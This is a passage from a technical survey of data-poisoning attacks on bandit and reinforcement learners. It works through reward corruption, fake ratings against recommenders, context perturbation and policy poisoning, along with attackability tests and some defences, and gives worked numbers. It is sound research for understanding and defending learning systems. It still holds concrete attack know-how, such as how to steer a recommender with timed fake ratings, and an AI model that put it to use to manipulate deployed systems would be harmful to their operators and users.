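The sampling term is small here, but its effect accumulates. If the attacker pushes the score down to 0.01 and then stops, the score averages only about 0.02 ten rounds later, because the site hardly ever shows A. If the site received A's reward in every round, the score would be back at 0.52 by then.

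*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) makes the same separation for a change in how strongly a learner weights one observation. An attacker with a record of the victim's data could replay it through an altered copy of the victim, but the replay holds the later data fixed, so it captures only the update term. Rege proves that even complete replay results cannot, in general, recover the full effect, and gives a bandit example where the replayed effect and the real one have opposite signs. The record is enough to recover the full effect if the learner influences the data only through action probabilities that the attacker knows, and if the recorded policy sometimes took the actions in question.

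### Why the sampling term is hard to estimate

An attacker can estimate the sampling term by simulating the victim many times and averaging the results. *DiCE* (2018) explains that this kind of estimate works even when the outcome itself has no usable derivative. But the estimate is very noisy. In the example above, the true value is 0.03, but a run that shows A gives $0.53 \times 2 = 1.06$ and a run that shows B gives $0.50 \times (-2) = -1.00$. Estimating the term to within about 0.01 takes more than 10,000 runs. The update term varies much less, with single runs giving 0.9 or 1.0.

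Subtracting a constant from the loss reduces the noise without changing the average. In this example, subtracting 0.515 removes the noise, since both kinds of run then give 0.03. No constant can remove it over hundreds of rounds, because each choice's contribution is multiplied by a final loss that also depends on all the other choices. The update term can also become noisy over long periods. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) warns that derivatives along a simulated path vary widely in many time-series problems, where small changes grow from step to step. Attackers of deep reinforcement learners therefore tend to use greedy approximations.

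Researchers disagree about how much accuracy an estimate loses when it leaves out the sampling term. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) warns that the resulting errors may compound exponentially over rounds of training. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL-IF* with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. For two simulated robots, they predicted the effect of removing parts of the training data, then retrained with freshly collected data and compared the results with the predictions. The rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.191 without the sampling term and 0.192 with it for one robot, and 0.218 either way for the other.

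The sampling term seems to have added almost nothing there, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds of training, and neither version predicted the results well. Liu and colleagues also prove that the term stays relatively small when learning rates are low and falling. That guarantee doesn't apply to learners that can abruptly abandon an option.

Many bandit algorithms always pick the arm with the highest score, so a small change in a reward has no effect on the choice until it changes the ranking and the learner switches arms. The derivative of the choice with respect to the reward is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the rewards. The standard attacks on bandits rely instead on a count of how often the learner will return to an arm that looks bad.

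### Why a logarithmic amount of corruption can be enough

Jun and colleagues begin with an attacker who knows the arms' mean rewards. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by slightly more than that arm's true advantage over the target. The target now looks like the best arm, so a good learner concentrates on it. The attacker changes nothing when the learner pulls the target, so the less often the learner tries other arms, the less corruption the attack needs. An efficient learner, whose regret grows as $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, pulls the other arms only about $\log T$ times, so the total corruption also grows as $\log T$.

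For example, suppose the target arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and its only rival has 0.7. The learner uses $\epsilon$-greedy exploration based on each arm's average reward, with an exploration probability of $\min(1, 10/t)$ in round $t$. Over 10,000 rounds the expected number of random choices is

$$10 + \sum_{t=11}^{10{,}000} \frac{10}{t} \approx 79.$$

About half of these, or roughly 40, go to the rival. The attacker lowers the rival's reward by 0.4 each time, so its mean appears to be 0.3. The total corruption is about 16. The learner pulls the inferior target arm in the other 9,960 or so rounds and loses 0.2 each time, for a regret of nearly 2,000.

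This assumes that the target has the higher average whenever the learner is not exploring. That is likely from the start if individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1. The first ten rounds are all random and give about five observations of each arm, so the apparent gap of 0.2 is about three standard deviations of the difference between the averages.

The table compares this with a learner that uses the same rewards but observes both arms in every round. The attacker lowers every observation of the rival by 0.4 in both cases.

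| Rounds | Rival's rewards seen by the bandit | Total corruption, bandit | Total corruption, both arms observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 | 11 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 16 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 62 | 25 | 400,000 |

Policy-dependent data make the attack harder to calculate but much cheaper to carry out, because the learner stops sampling what looks bad.

Keeping the total corruption small depends on the learner exploring less over time. If it explored in 10 percent of rounds forever, it would try the rival about 500 times in 10,000 rounds, and the total corruption would be 200 and grow in proportion to $T$. It also depends on lowering the rival's rewards rather than raising the target's. Jun and colleagues point out that raising the target's rewards requires a change in almost every round, since the learner pulls the target almost every time. Raising them by 0.4 in this example would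 take a total corruption of nearly 4,000. When arms share features, as in linear bandits, lowering a rival's rewards can also lower the target's estimate, so for some targets no attack can succeed with total corruption that grows more slowly than $T$.

### Attacking without knowing the mean rewards

Real attackers rarely know the mean rewards. Guessing one fixed reduction for all arms is risky, because the attack fails if the guess is too small. If the attacker in the example lowers the rival's reward by only 0.15 per pull, the rival still seems better, at 0.55. The learner keeps pulling it almost every time, so the attack fails even though the attacker removes a total of about 1,500 in reward over 10,000 rounds.

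Jun and colleagues solve this by letting the attacker estimate the means from the rewards that pass by. Against $\epsilon$-greedy, the attacker lowers each reward from a rival arm $i$ just enough to keep

$$\hat\mu_i \le \hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K), \qquad \beta(N) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\Big(2\log(\pi N) + \log\frac{K}{3\delta}\Big)}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward the learner has recorded for arm $i$, $K$ is both the number of arms and the label of the target, and $N_K$ is the number of times the learner has pulled the target. The noise in a single reward has scale $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The margin $2\beta$ is included because early luck may have inflated the target's average, which would later fall.

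The arithmetic at each step is simple. Suppose the rival's four recorded rewards add up to 1.2, the limit is 0.3, and a genuine reward of 0.7 arrives. The five rewards would total 1.9, but the limit allows only 1.5 (5 × 0.3), so the attacker subtracts 0.4. The rule depends on the learner's history but involves no planning.

In a simulation with a gap of 0.1 between two arms, a learner that explored with probability $1/t$ pulled the inferior target arm 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds when attacked, and six times without the attack.

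### Learners that explore where they are uncertain

The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) doesn't explore at random. It always pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of times it has pulled arm $i$. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an arm with ten pulls has a bonus of 0.29 at round 10,000, and one with forty pulls has a bonus of 0.14. An arm that the learner neglects slowly gains a higher bonus, until UCB tries it again.

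The attack by Jun and colleagues keeps each rival's average below the target's by an extra margin $\Delta_0$. UCB then returns to the rival only when its bonus has outgrown the margin, and pulls it at most

$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$$

times. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, a margin of 0.1 allows up to 85 pulls and a margin of 0.3 only 11. If the rival's true advantage is 0.2, and we ignore the allowance for noise, the total corruption is at most about 25 with the smaller margin and about 6 with the larger one. Changing each reward more therefore reduces the total. In simulations of 10 million rounds, UCB pulled the target in all but two rounds under attack, compared with 156 times without one.

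Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, explains how far this can go. If UCB pulls a rival $c$ times and the rival's true advantage is $\Delta$, the attacker has to spend roughly

$$c\Delta + 3\sigma\sqrt{c \log T}.$$

This is smallest when $c$ is 1. With $\Delta = 0.2$ and the other numbers as before, it comes to 1.1 for one pull and 13.8 for forty. An attacker who knows $T$ can make one large change to each rival at the start. For an attacker who does not know $T$, Zuo gives a rule that raises the margin by 10 percent with each pull. UCB then pulls a rival at most 12 times in 10,000 rounds, and at most 16 times in a billion.

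The total corruption grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log T}$ under this attack, and Zuo proves that it cannot grow more slowly in any successful attack on UCB. Against $\epsilon$-greedy with exploration proportional to $1/t$, it must grow at least as fast as $\Delta \log T$. The attacker cannot influence random exploration, but can make UCB choose an arm less often. An attacker who knows how UCB works can therefore steer it with less corruption than $\epsilon$-greedy, even though UCB is usually the more efficient learner.

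### An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an attack that no longer requires knowing which algorithm the victim runs. The attacker keeps its own average of each arm's genuine rewards. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by the estimated gap between that arm and the target, plus an allowance for the uncertainty in each estimate. If the estimates are 0.7 for the pulled arm and 0.5 for the target, with allowances of 0.15 and 0.05, the attacker lowers the reward by 0.4. The allowances shrink as data accumulate. The attack works against any learner whose regret grows as $\log T$, and the total corruption also grows as $\log T$.

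The general attack doesn't require knowing the learner's algorithm, but it still needs access to every reward. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, it needed slightly more corruption than the tailored attack against $\epsilon$-greedy, but much more against UCB. It makes the other arms look only slightly worse than the target, so UCB keeps trying them. The tailored attack prevents this by making the gap larger.

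It also matters whether the attacker acts before or after the learner chooses an arm. Liu and Shroff contrast their result with research on learners that provably tolerate corruption, where the attacker must fix the changes to all arms before the learner chooses. That attacker cannot save effort by waiting to see which arm the learner pulls.

An attacker can also change the learner's chosen action instead of its rewards. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) shows that such an attacker can steer UCB at logarithmic cost without knowing the mean rewards. The paper also presents a defence for a learner that knows an upper limit $A$ on the total attack cost. The defence keeps regret from growing faster than the larger of $\log T$ and $A$, so an attack can no longer cause a large loss when $A$ is small.

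If the learner updates in batches, the problem becomes one-shot again. Suppose a news site shows articles all day and updates its bandit overnight. By evening, the attacker knows which articles the site showed and how often, and only has to change the stored rewards so that the target article scores highest. Liu and Shroff show that for $\epsilon$-greedy and UCB, finding these changes is a quadratic program with linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 stored rounds, the attack always succeeded. The changes were less than 10 percent of the size of the original rewards for $\epsilon$-greedy and less than 2 percent for UCB. However, the attacker's goal was only to control the next choice, and the site would collect genuine data again the following day.

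### Limited rewards and fake records

The single large change that works so well against UCB has a practical problem. Lowering a reward of 0.7 by 1.1 gives −0.4, and no one can leave a negative number of clicks. The fake accounts that Zeng and colleagues study can submit only valid ratings. To lower a rival's average from $\hat\mu_i$ to some level $\ell$ with fake ratings of $r_{\min}$, the lowest possible value, the attacker needs

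$$n = \frac{\hat\mu_i - \ell}{\ell - r_{\min}}\, N_i$$

of them. If the rival has 100 genuine ratings with an average of 0.7 and the lowest rating is 0, bringing the average down to 0.3 takes 133 fake ratings. Bringing it down to 0.05 takes 1,300. The attack therefore becomes impractical when the target's own mean is close to the lowest rating, because the rivals have to look even worse.

Against UCB, fake ratings help the attacker both by lowering the rival arm's average and by adding to its records, which shrinks its uncertainty bonus. Zeng and colleagues prove that once the rival's average is far enough below the target's, UCB is unlikely to choose the rival again before round $\exp(N_i\delta_0^2)$, where $N_i$ is the rival's number of records and a larger $\delta_0$ requires a larger gap between the averages. With $\delta_0 = 0.3$, that is about round 8,100 for an arm with 100 records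 and about round 66 million for one with 200.

They tested the attack on ten films with real average ratings and made the least popular film the target. Over a million rounds, counting both fake and genuine records, UCB selected the target 99.68 percent of the time. The result was the same when the attacker could submit at most ten fake ratings at once and had to wait between batches. When the attacker used the same fake ratings at random times, UCB selected the target 0.02 percent of the time, so the attack depended on its timing. In a separate experiment, the attack needed about 18 fake records on average to control Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws a plausible value for each arm at random and picks the arm with the highest value.

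These learners accepted every rating, and they received genuine ratings only for what they recommended. In practice, people also find and review restaurants without a recommender's help. Zeng and colleagues note that if such reviews keep arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may need fake ratings in proportion to $T$. The attack would then lose the advantage it got from policy-dependent data.

Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, consider an attacker who can add fake records only before the learner goes into service. If the target's mean is well above the lowest reward, the number of fake records still grows only as $K \log T$. If it is very close to the lowest reward, the attacker has to promote the target as well as suppress its rivals. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the attacker wants to keep the target's average at $\rho$. Fake top ratings have to outweigh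 about $T$ genuine poor ones, and each rival needs enough fake zeros to shrink its bonus below $\rho$. The total is roughly

$$\rho T + (K-1)\frac{9\sigma^2 \log T}{\rho^2}.$$

At the best choice of $\rho$, two thirds of the fake records promote the target and one third suppress its rivals. The total grows as $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$, which is sublinear but can still be large. With ten arms, a million rounds and $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, or 12 percent of all the data. Over a billion rounds, the share falls to 1.4 percent.

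*Beyond Reward Suppression* tested this attack on a film with only 11 positive ratings out of 669. UCB chose the film in every round after deployment. When an attacker only lowered the rivals' rewards, within the valid range, UCB still chose other films in nearly half of the one million rounds, even though that attacker could intervene throughout. The successful attacker never reacted to the learner, but it had to know the learner's algorithm and how long the learner would run.

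### Changing what the learner sees before it chooses

Before each choice, a contextual bandit receives information such as a reader's age and reading history. A neural contextual bandit uses a neural network to predict rewards from this information. An attacker who alters the information can affect both the immediate choice, as in an evasion attack, and what the network learns from the round, as in a poisoning attack.

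Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, present an attack of this kind, called AdvBandit. It is black-box with respect to the learner: the attacker sees the true contexts and the learner's choices, but not its rewards, parameters or gradients. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a substitute model to reproduce the victim's recent choices, and retrains it regularly because the victim keeps learning.
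2. It scores each new context by the chance of success, the likely damage and the risk of detection, and attacks only if the score is high enough for the remaining budget.
3. A second bandit algorithm, which the attacker runs, chooses how much weight to give to effectiveness, to keeping the altered data statistically normal, and to avoiding sudden changes between attacks.
4. PGD then finds a small change to the context that makes the substitute model favour a poor arm.

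The attacker learns these weights from experience instead of calculating the long-term effect of each change. In tests on Yelp restaurant reviews, the attack succeeded 78.8 percent of the time against a standard neural version of UCB and 66.0 percent against a neural version of Thompson sampling, whose random choices are harder to steer. It succeeded 58.2 and 53.4 percent of the time against two algorithms built to resist corruption.

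Across three datasets, AdvBandit made the more resistant of these two algorithms pull the attacker's chosen arms at a rate of 0.47 to 0.55, compared with 0.21 to 0.33 under the best earlier attack. With 200 attacks in 5,000 rounds, AdvBandit caused 2.8 times as much regret as the earlier attacks and took 3.5 times as long to run, about 132 seconds. Its running time rose from 59 seconds for 50 attacks to 389 seconds for 400.

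These success rates are much lower than the near-total control in the reward attacks, though the tasks are very different. AdvBandit's target changes from round to round, it attacks only a small share of rounds, and the victim still receives genuine rewards for its choices. Accordingly, the guaranteed minimum damage that Telikani and Gandomi prove grows in proportion to the number of attacked rounds. In the two-arm example, by contrast, about 40 altered rewards were enough to mislead the learner in nearly 10,000 rounds.

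## Which policies an attacker can teach with a fixed change of rewards

Against a bandit, an attacker only has to make each rival arm look worse than the target. In an MDP, an action's value also includes the rewards that follow it, so one false reward can change the values of actions several steps earlier. In the simplest attack, the attacker designs a poisoned environment before the victim starts to learn. This is a copy of the real environment with the rewards changed so that the target policy is the best one. The victim learns from this copy, and any learner that can find the best policy will find the target policy, so the attacker never has to predict the victim's updates.

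### Poisoning a stored batch

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma et al., 2019) studies a victim that learns from a stored log, in which each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The victim averages the rewards for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and computes the best policy for the resulting MDP. The attacker sees the whole log, knows how the victim makes its estimates, and may change only the rewards.

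This is a bilevel problem, because the victim's planning sits inside the attacker's optimization. But the attacker already knows which policy the planning should produce, and this makes the problem much easier. The Bellman equation for an optimal policy contains a maximum over the next action. The attacker can replace that maximum with the target policy's action, and then require this action to be the best one:

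$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s')),$$

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s).$$

Here $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ are the victim's estimates, $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy, and the margin $\varepsilon > 0$ rules out ties. Both conditions are linear in the rewards and Q-values, so finding the smallest change of rewards that satisfies them is a convex program. In this respect the reinforcement learner is easier to poison than Biggio and colleagues' support vector machine, where the attacker could at best find a good local maximum.

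Ma and colleagues give an example with two states, A and B. In each state, staying gives a reward of 1 and moving to the other state gives 0. The log contains one record of each action in each state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever has a discounted return of 10, and moving once and then staying has a return of 9. The attacker wants the victim to move at every step, with a margin of 1. The program swaps the two rewards, setting the reward for staying to 0 and the reward for moving to 1. This changes four rewards by 1 each, so the attack has a Euclidean length of 2. Subtracting 1 from all four rewards would be a change of the same length, but the victim would still stay.

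An attacker who may change rewards by any amount can teach this kind of victim any policy. Ma and colleagues prove this by working backwards from a Q-table that gives the target action a value of $\varepsilon$ in every state and all other actions a value of 0. The best value in the next state is always $\varepsilon$, so the Bellman equation requires a reward of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for target actions and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ for the rest. With a margin of $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, these rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. The same calculation turns any Q-table into exactly one set of rewards, so an attacker can choose the table and then compute the rewards.

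The reward changes can be small. In one experiment, the victim learned from 400 records to steer a simulated vehicle to a certain point. The attacker made it steer to a different point with reward changes that had a total length of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. But this victim assumed that its losses were quadratic, so the attacker could teach it only policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss. The victim's model of the world can therefore prevent an attacker from teaching some policies, even if the attacker can change every reward in the log.

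An attacker who makes the smallest change that achieves the margin also gives the victim a clue, because the policies it had to suppress end up worse than the target by exactly that margin. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes a learner that looks for these near-ties, works out which true rewards could have led to them, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case score under those rewards. In a four-state example, a learner without the defence adopts the target policy, which has a true score of −0.42, while the defended learner's policy scores 0.03 and the best policy scores 0.34. The defence works only if the attacker has made the smallest possible change, and an attacker who faces an online learner has a good reason to make a larger one.

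### Feeding poisoned rewards to an online learner

The attacker of an online learner replaces each reward as it arrives, because there is no log to alter. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker knows the original MDP but not the victim's algorithm or parameters. It requires only that the victim's regret grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$. If departing from the target policy loses at least $\varepsilon$ in the poisoned environment, the number of departures is at most about the regret divided by $\varepsilon$, so the share of steps on which the victim departs shrinks as $T$ grows.

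Rakhsha and colleagues judge an attack by the average size of its reward changes per step, where smaller is better. By this measure, the best attack on a stored log can be a poor one online. In the two-state example, that attack raises the reward from 0 to 1 whenever the victim moves. A victim that has learned to move collects this false reward at every step, so the changes add up to 10,000 over 10,000 steps.

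The attacker can instead leave the reward for moving at 0 and lower the reward for staying from 1 to −1. Moving forever is then worth 0 and staying once is worth −1, so the margin is still 1. This attack has a length of 2.83 instead of 2, but if the victim tries staying 100 times in 10,000 steps, the changes add up to only 200. As in the bandit attacks, the attacker saves effort by never changing the rewards of the target action.

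Finding the best attack of this kind takes little computation. With 20 states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to compare the target policy only with the 40 that differ from it in a single state. The attacker then lowers the reward of each non-target action just enough to achieve the margin. In a simulation with four states, the average change this attack made to the rewards fell towards zero, while the total change made by attacks that also altered the target's rewards grew in proportion to time.

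An attacker may also be able to change the transitions, for example by manipulating market demand when the victim manages inventory. This is harder because changing the transitions changes how often the victim visits each state, so the optimization is generally not convex. Sometimes it has no solution, as when every action gives the same reward in every state and no change of transitions can make one policy better than another. In the four-state simulation, attacks on the rewards could achieve every margin up to 1, but attacks on the transitions failed for margins above 0.85. In a version with 100 states, finding the reward attack took 0.8 seconds, and finding an approximate transition attack took 157 seconds.

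The problem becomes convex again if the attacker leaves the target policy's own transitions alone and changes only where other actions lead. One such attack sends the victim towards the worst state whenever it departs from the target policy. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended these results to attackers who change rewards and transitions together, which reduces how much they have to change overall, and to victims that discount later rewards, such as Q-learning.

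### How far each reward has to change

These attackers could change a reward by any amount. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) let the attacker change any single reward by at most $\Delta$. They judge an attack by the expected number of steps in which the victim's Q-table does not favour the target policy, and call the attack feasible if this number is finite.

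The main example is a chain of five states with the goal at the right end. The agent can move left or right. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving left from the left end leaves the agent where it is. The best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the agent to move right everywhere except at the left end, where it should keep moving left. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true Q-values are as follows.

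| State | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 0.385 | 0.247 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.247 |
| 3 | 0.710 | 0.385 |
| 4 (next to the goal) | 0.900 | 0.539 |

The attacker has to reverse the order in the first row, where the gap is 0.1385 before rounding. Adding $\Delta$ to every reward forever would raise a Q-value by at most

$$\Delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

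Zhang and colleagues prove that no attack can do better in the long run, even one that reacts to the victim's Q-table at every step. The proof compares the victim with an imaginary Q-learner that takes the same steps but always receives the true reward plus $\Delta$. If the two start with the same table, the victim's entries never exceed the imaginary learner's. The same argument with $-\Delta$ gives a lower bound. The proof assumes that the learning rate falls in the usual way and that the victim keeps trying every action in every state.

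To reverse the order, the attacker has to raise one entry and lower the other until they meet. Each can move by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the attack is impossible if

$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma) \times \text{gap}}{2} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.1385}{2} \approx 0.0069.$$

Below this threshold the victim of the chain attack eventually learns the best policy, whatever the attacker does. In general there are two thresholds. Below the first, which depends on the smallest gap in any state, the victim learns the best policy. Below the second, which depends on the largest gap that the target policy has to overcome, the attacker cannot impose that policy, though the victim may not learn the best one either. In the chain attack the two thresholds are equal because the left end has the smallest gap and is the only state where the attacker wants a different action. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting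 a learner by choosing rewards that leave large gaps between the best action and the rest.

A second threshold guarantees that an attack exists. The attacker designs a new Q-table and converts it into rewards with the Bellman equation, as in the batch attack. Changing every entry by at most $x$ changes any reward by at most $(1+\gamma)x$, where $x$ comes from the entry itself and $\gamma x$ from the best entry in the next state. An attacker with limit $\Delta$ can therefore raise the target action's entry by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and lower its rival's by the same amount. This closes the gap if

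$$\Delta > \frac{(1+\gamma) \times \text{gap}}{2} = \frac{1.9 \times 0.1385}{2} \approx 0.132.$$

A simplified version shows what happens to the rewards. Suppose the attacker raises "left" at the left end by 0.07, to 0.317, lowers "right" by 0.07, to 0.315, and keeps the rest of the Q-table as it was. Walking into the wall now leads back to a state worth 0.317, so its reward must be $0.317 - 0.9 \times 0.317 \approx 0.032$ instead of −0.1. The full list of changes is short:

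- the reward for walking into the wall rises by 0.132;
- the reward for moving right from the left end falls by 0.070;
- the reward for moving left from state 2 rises by 0.062, to make up for the lower value of the left end.

The attacker could skip the last change, since it only keeps an action the attacker doesn't want from looking worse. The recipe is a convenient way to prove that an attack exists, but it changes the rewards more than necessary.

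The two thresholds differ by a factor of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 here and would be 199 with a discount factor of 0.99. Neither threshold determines what happens at limits between them. In simulations of 100,000 steps with a limit of 0.1, every attack Zhang and colleagues tried kept its cost far below 100,000, so a limit of 0.132 is sufficient but not necessary. A fixed attack can also be very slow, because the victim has to reach the left end by chance before it can learn anything there.

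The attacker faces a trade-off between the size of each change and the total amount of change. The recipe above adds 0.132 every time the agent walks into the wall, which the trained agent keeps doing, so the total keeps growing. If the attacker leaves that reward alone, walking into the wall forever is worth $-0.1/(1-0.9) = -1$. Moving right has to look even worse than that, so the attacker must lower its reward by more than 1.385. An attacker who wants to stop changing rewards once the victim has learned the policy therefore needs changes about ten times as large.

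### A test for a given target policy

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this requirement into their test for linear MDPs. A vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features describes each state-action pair, and the reward at step $h$ of an episode is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$. The test looks for false reward parameters $\theta_h^\dagger$ that give the target policy the largest possible margin $\epsilon$, subject to three constraints:

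$$\begin{aligned}
Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) &\ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s),\\
\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta_h^\dagger &= \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta_h,\\
\|\theta_h^\dagger\|_2 &\le \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint makes the target action better than every alternative by at least $\epsilon$. The second keeps the target action's reward at its true value, so the attacker changes no rewards when the victim follows the target policy. Both apply only in states that the target policy visits, because a victim that follows it never sees the others. The third constraint bounds the false rewards. Since the Q-values are linear in $\theta^\dagger$, the problem is a convex program.

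If the largest margin is positive, the attacker gives the victim false rewards whenever it departs from the target policy. Each departure then loses at least $\epsilon$ in the rewards the victim sees, so a victim with regret $R_T$ can make at most $R_T/\epsilon$ departures. With a margin of 0.1 and a regret of $\sqrt{T}$, the limit is 10,000 departures in a million episodes, or 100,000 in a hundred million. Each departure requires only a limited change of rewards, so the total change the attacker makes grows more slowly than $T$.

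Shared features can make a positive margin impossible. Suppose episodes last one step and there are three actions: A with features $(1,0)$, B with features $(0,1)$, and C with features $(0.5,0.5)$. Their true rewards are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. C's reward is always the average of the other two, so C can never be strictly the best. The attacker's best option is to set the rewards of A and B to 0.6 as well, which gives a margin of zero. If C had a feature of its own, the attacker could make C strictly the best by lowering A's reward.

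Giving A and B false rewards that don't fit the linear model doesn't get around this when the victim fits that model to all its data and adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does. If the victim has mostly chosen C, the true rewards from C keep the average of its estimates for A and B at about 0.6. At least one of them therefore looks about as good as C. It also has a larger bonus than C, because the victim has tried it less often, so the victim keeps going back to it.

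The general proof uses a learner of this type, called LSVI-UCB. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable only if an attack at sublinear cost exists against every no-regret learner, so finding one learner with no such attack is enough to show that an environment isn't attackable. LSVI-UCB has no defence against poisoning, although the proof uses a version with a stronger penalty on large parameters than the original. The result doesn't show whether some other no-regret learner could be attacked at sublinear cost in the same environment. It also applies to one target policy at a time, and an attacker who would accept any of several policies can test each of them.

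### How well the test predicts attacks

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a neural network to learn features that made three simulated control tasks approximately linear. The attacker wanted HalfCheetah to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. The learned features varied from run to run, so the test classified some versions of each task as vulnerable and others as robust. The researchers collected 100 versions of each kind and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes.

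They judged the attacks by whether the total corruption levelled off and whether the victim learned the target behaviour. The table shows how often each result matched the test's prediction.

| Task | Vulnerable: corruption levelled off | Vulnerable: victim learned the target | Robust: corruption did not level off | Robust: victim did not learn the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
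| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test was right 97 to 100 percent of the time when it predicted success, and 88 to 95 percent of the time when it predicted failure. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that fails in 20,000 episodes might succeed if it were better designed or ran longer.

The physics of HalfCheetah was the same in every run, yet the test classified some versions as vulnerable and others as robust. Each result therefore applies to the task as described by a particular set of learned features, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for the original task. A designer who wanted a robust system could rely on the test only if the victim used those features.

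### Rewards that cannot go below zero

Reward poisoning can also fail for reasons other than features. According to Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, Rangi and colleagues constructed an MDP in 2022 with ordinary, separate states in which reward poisoning cannot impose a certain target policy. Its episodes last two steps, and the target's margin on the test is −0.1.

This can happen in the video service when rewards have a lowest possible value. Suppose the attacker wants the service to show new users the clip, worth 1, instead of the episode, worth 1.8. The attacker can remove clicks but cannot make them negative.

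The episode's immediate reward is already zero, so the attacker has to erase the two clicks that come the following day. If only people who saw the episode return, the attacker has to erase few clicks in total. The episode soon looks worthless, so the service stops showing it and there are no more clicks to erase.

Now suppose some users arrive directly in the returning state, perhaps because a friend recommended the series. The service collects their two clicks whatever it shows to new users. Erasing clicks only for people who saw the episode would achieve little, because there would soon be few of them and the service would average their zeros with the genuine clicks of everyone else. The attacker would have to keep erasing clicks from a steady stream of returning users, or add false clicks to the clip for nearly every new user. Either way, the total change to the rewards would grow in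 proportion to the number of users. Without these continuing changes, the largest possible margin is $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$.

A bandit lacks this protection, because an attacker who can reduce a rival headline's clicks to zero can always make it look worse than a target headline that earns some. In the video service, the episode's value depends on rewards in a later state, and the service keeps collecting true data about that state while it follows the target policy. Even a recommender with no defence against poisoning would therefore go on showing the episode.

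## Reward poisoning that responds to the learner's current state

A reward poisoning attack is non-adaptive if it changes rewards in a fixed way, regardless of what the victim has learned so far. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses such attacks because the victim then trains in an environment that does not change, so the attacker can predict roughly how it will behave. However, a fixed attack can take longer to work than the victim will ever run, even if it is certain to work eventually.

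### Waiting for the victim to explore

In the five-state chain, the target policy differs from the optimal policy only at the left end, where the attacker wants the victim to keep walking into the wall instead of moving right. Each episode starts in the state next to the goal, so a victim that has learned to move right rarely reaches the left end.

Suppose the victim explores with probability 0.1. With two actions, it then moves left on 5 percent of steps. Let $D_k$ be the average number of steps it needs to get from $k$ places left of the start to $k+1$ places. At the start a failed attempt loses nothing, because the victim reaches the goal and begins again in the same state, so $D_0 = 1/0.05 = 20$. Farther left, it still needs 20 attempts on average, but each of the 19 failures takes it one place back to the right, and it has to make up that ground before trying again:

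$$D_k = 20 + 19\,D_{k-1}.$$

The three moves to the left end therefore take 20, 400 and 7,620 steps, or 8,040 in total. Adding one state to the chain raises the total to 152,840.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues ran their fixed attack on this chain 1,000 times, changing any reward by at most 0.2. The victim's Q-table failed to match the target policy for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps, and most of that time was evidently spent waiting for the victim to reach the left end. A victim with an exploration rate of 1 percent instead of 10 would take far longer to poison, because it would need about 8 million steps to get there.

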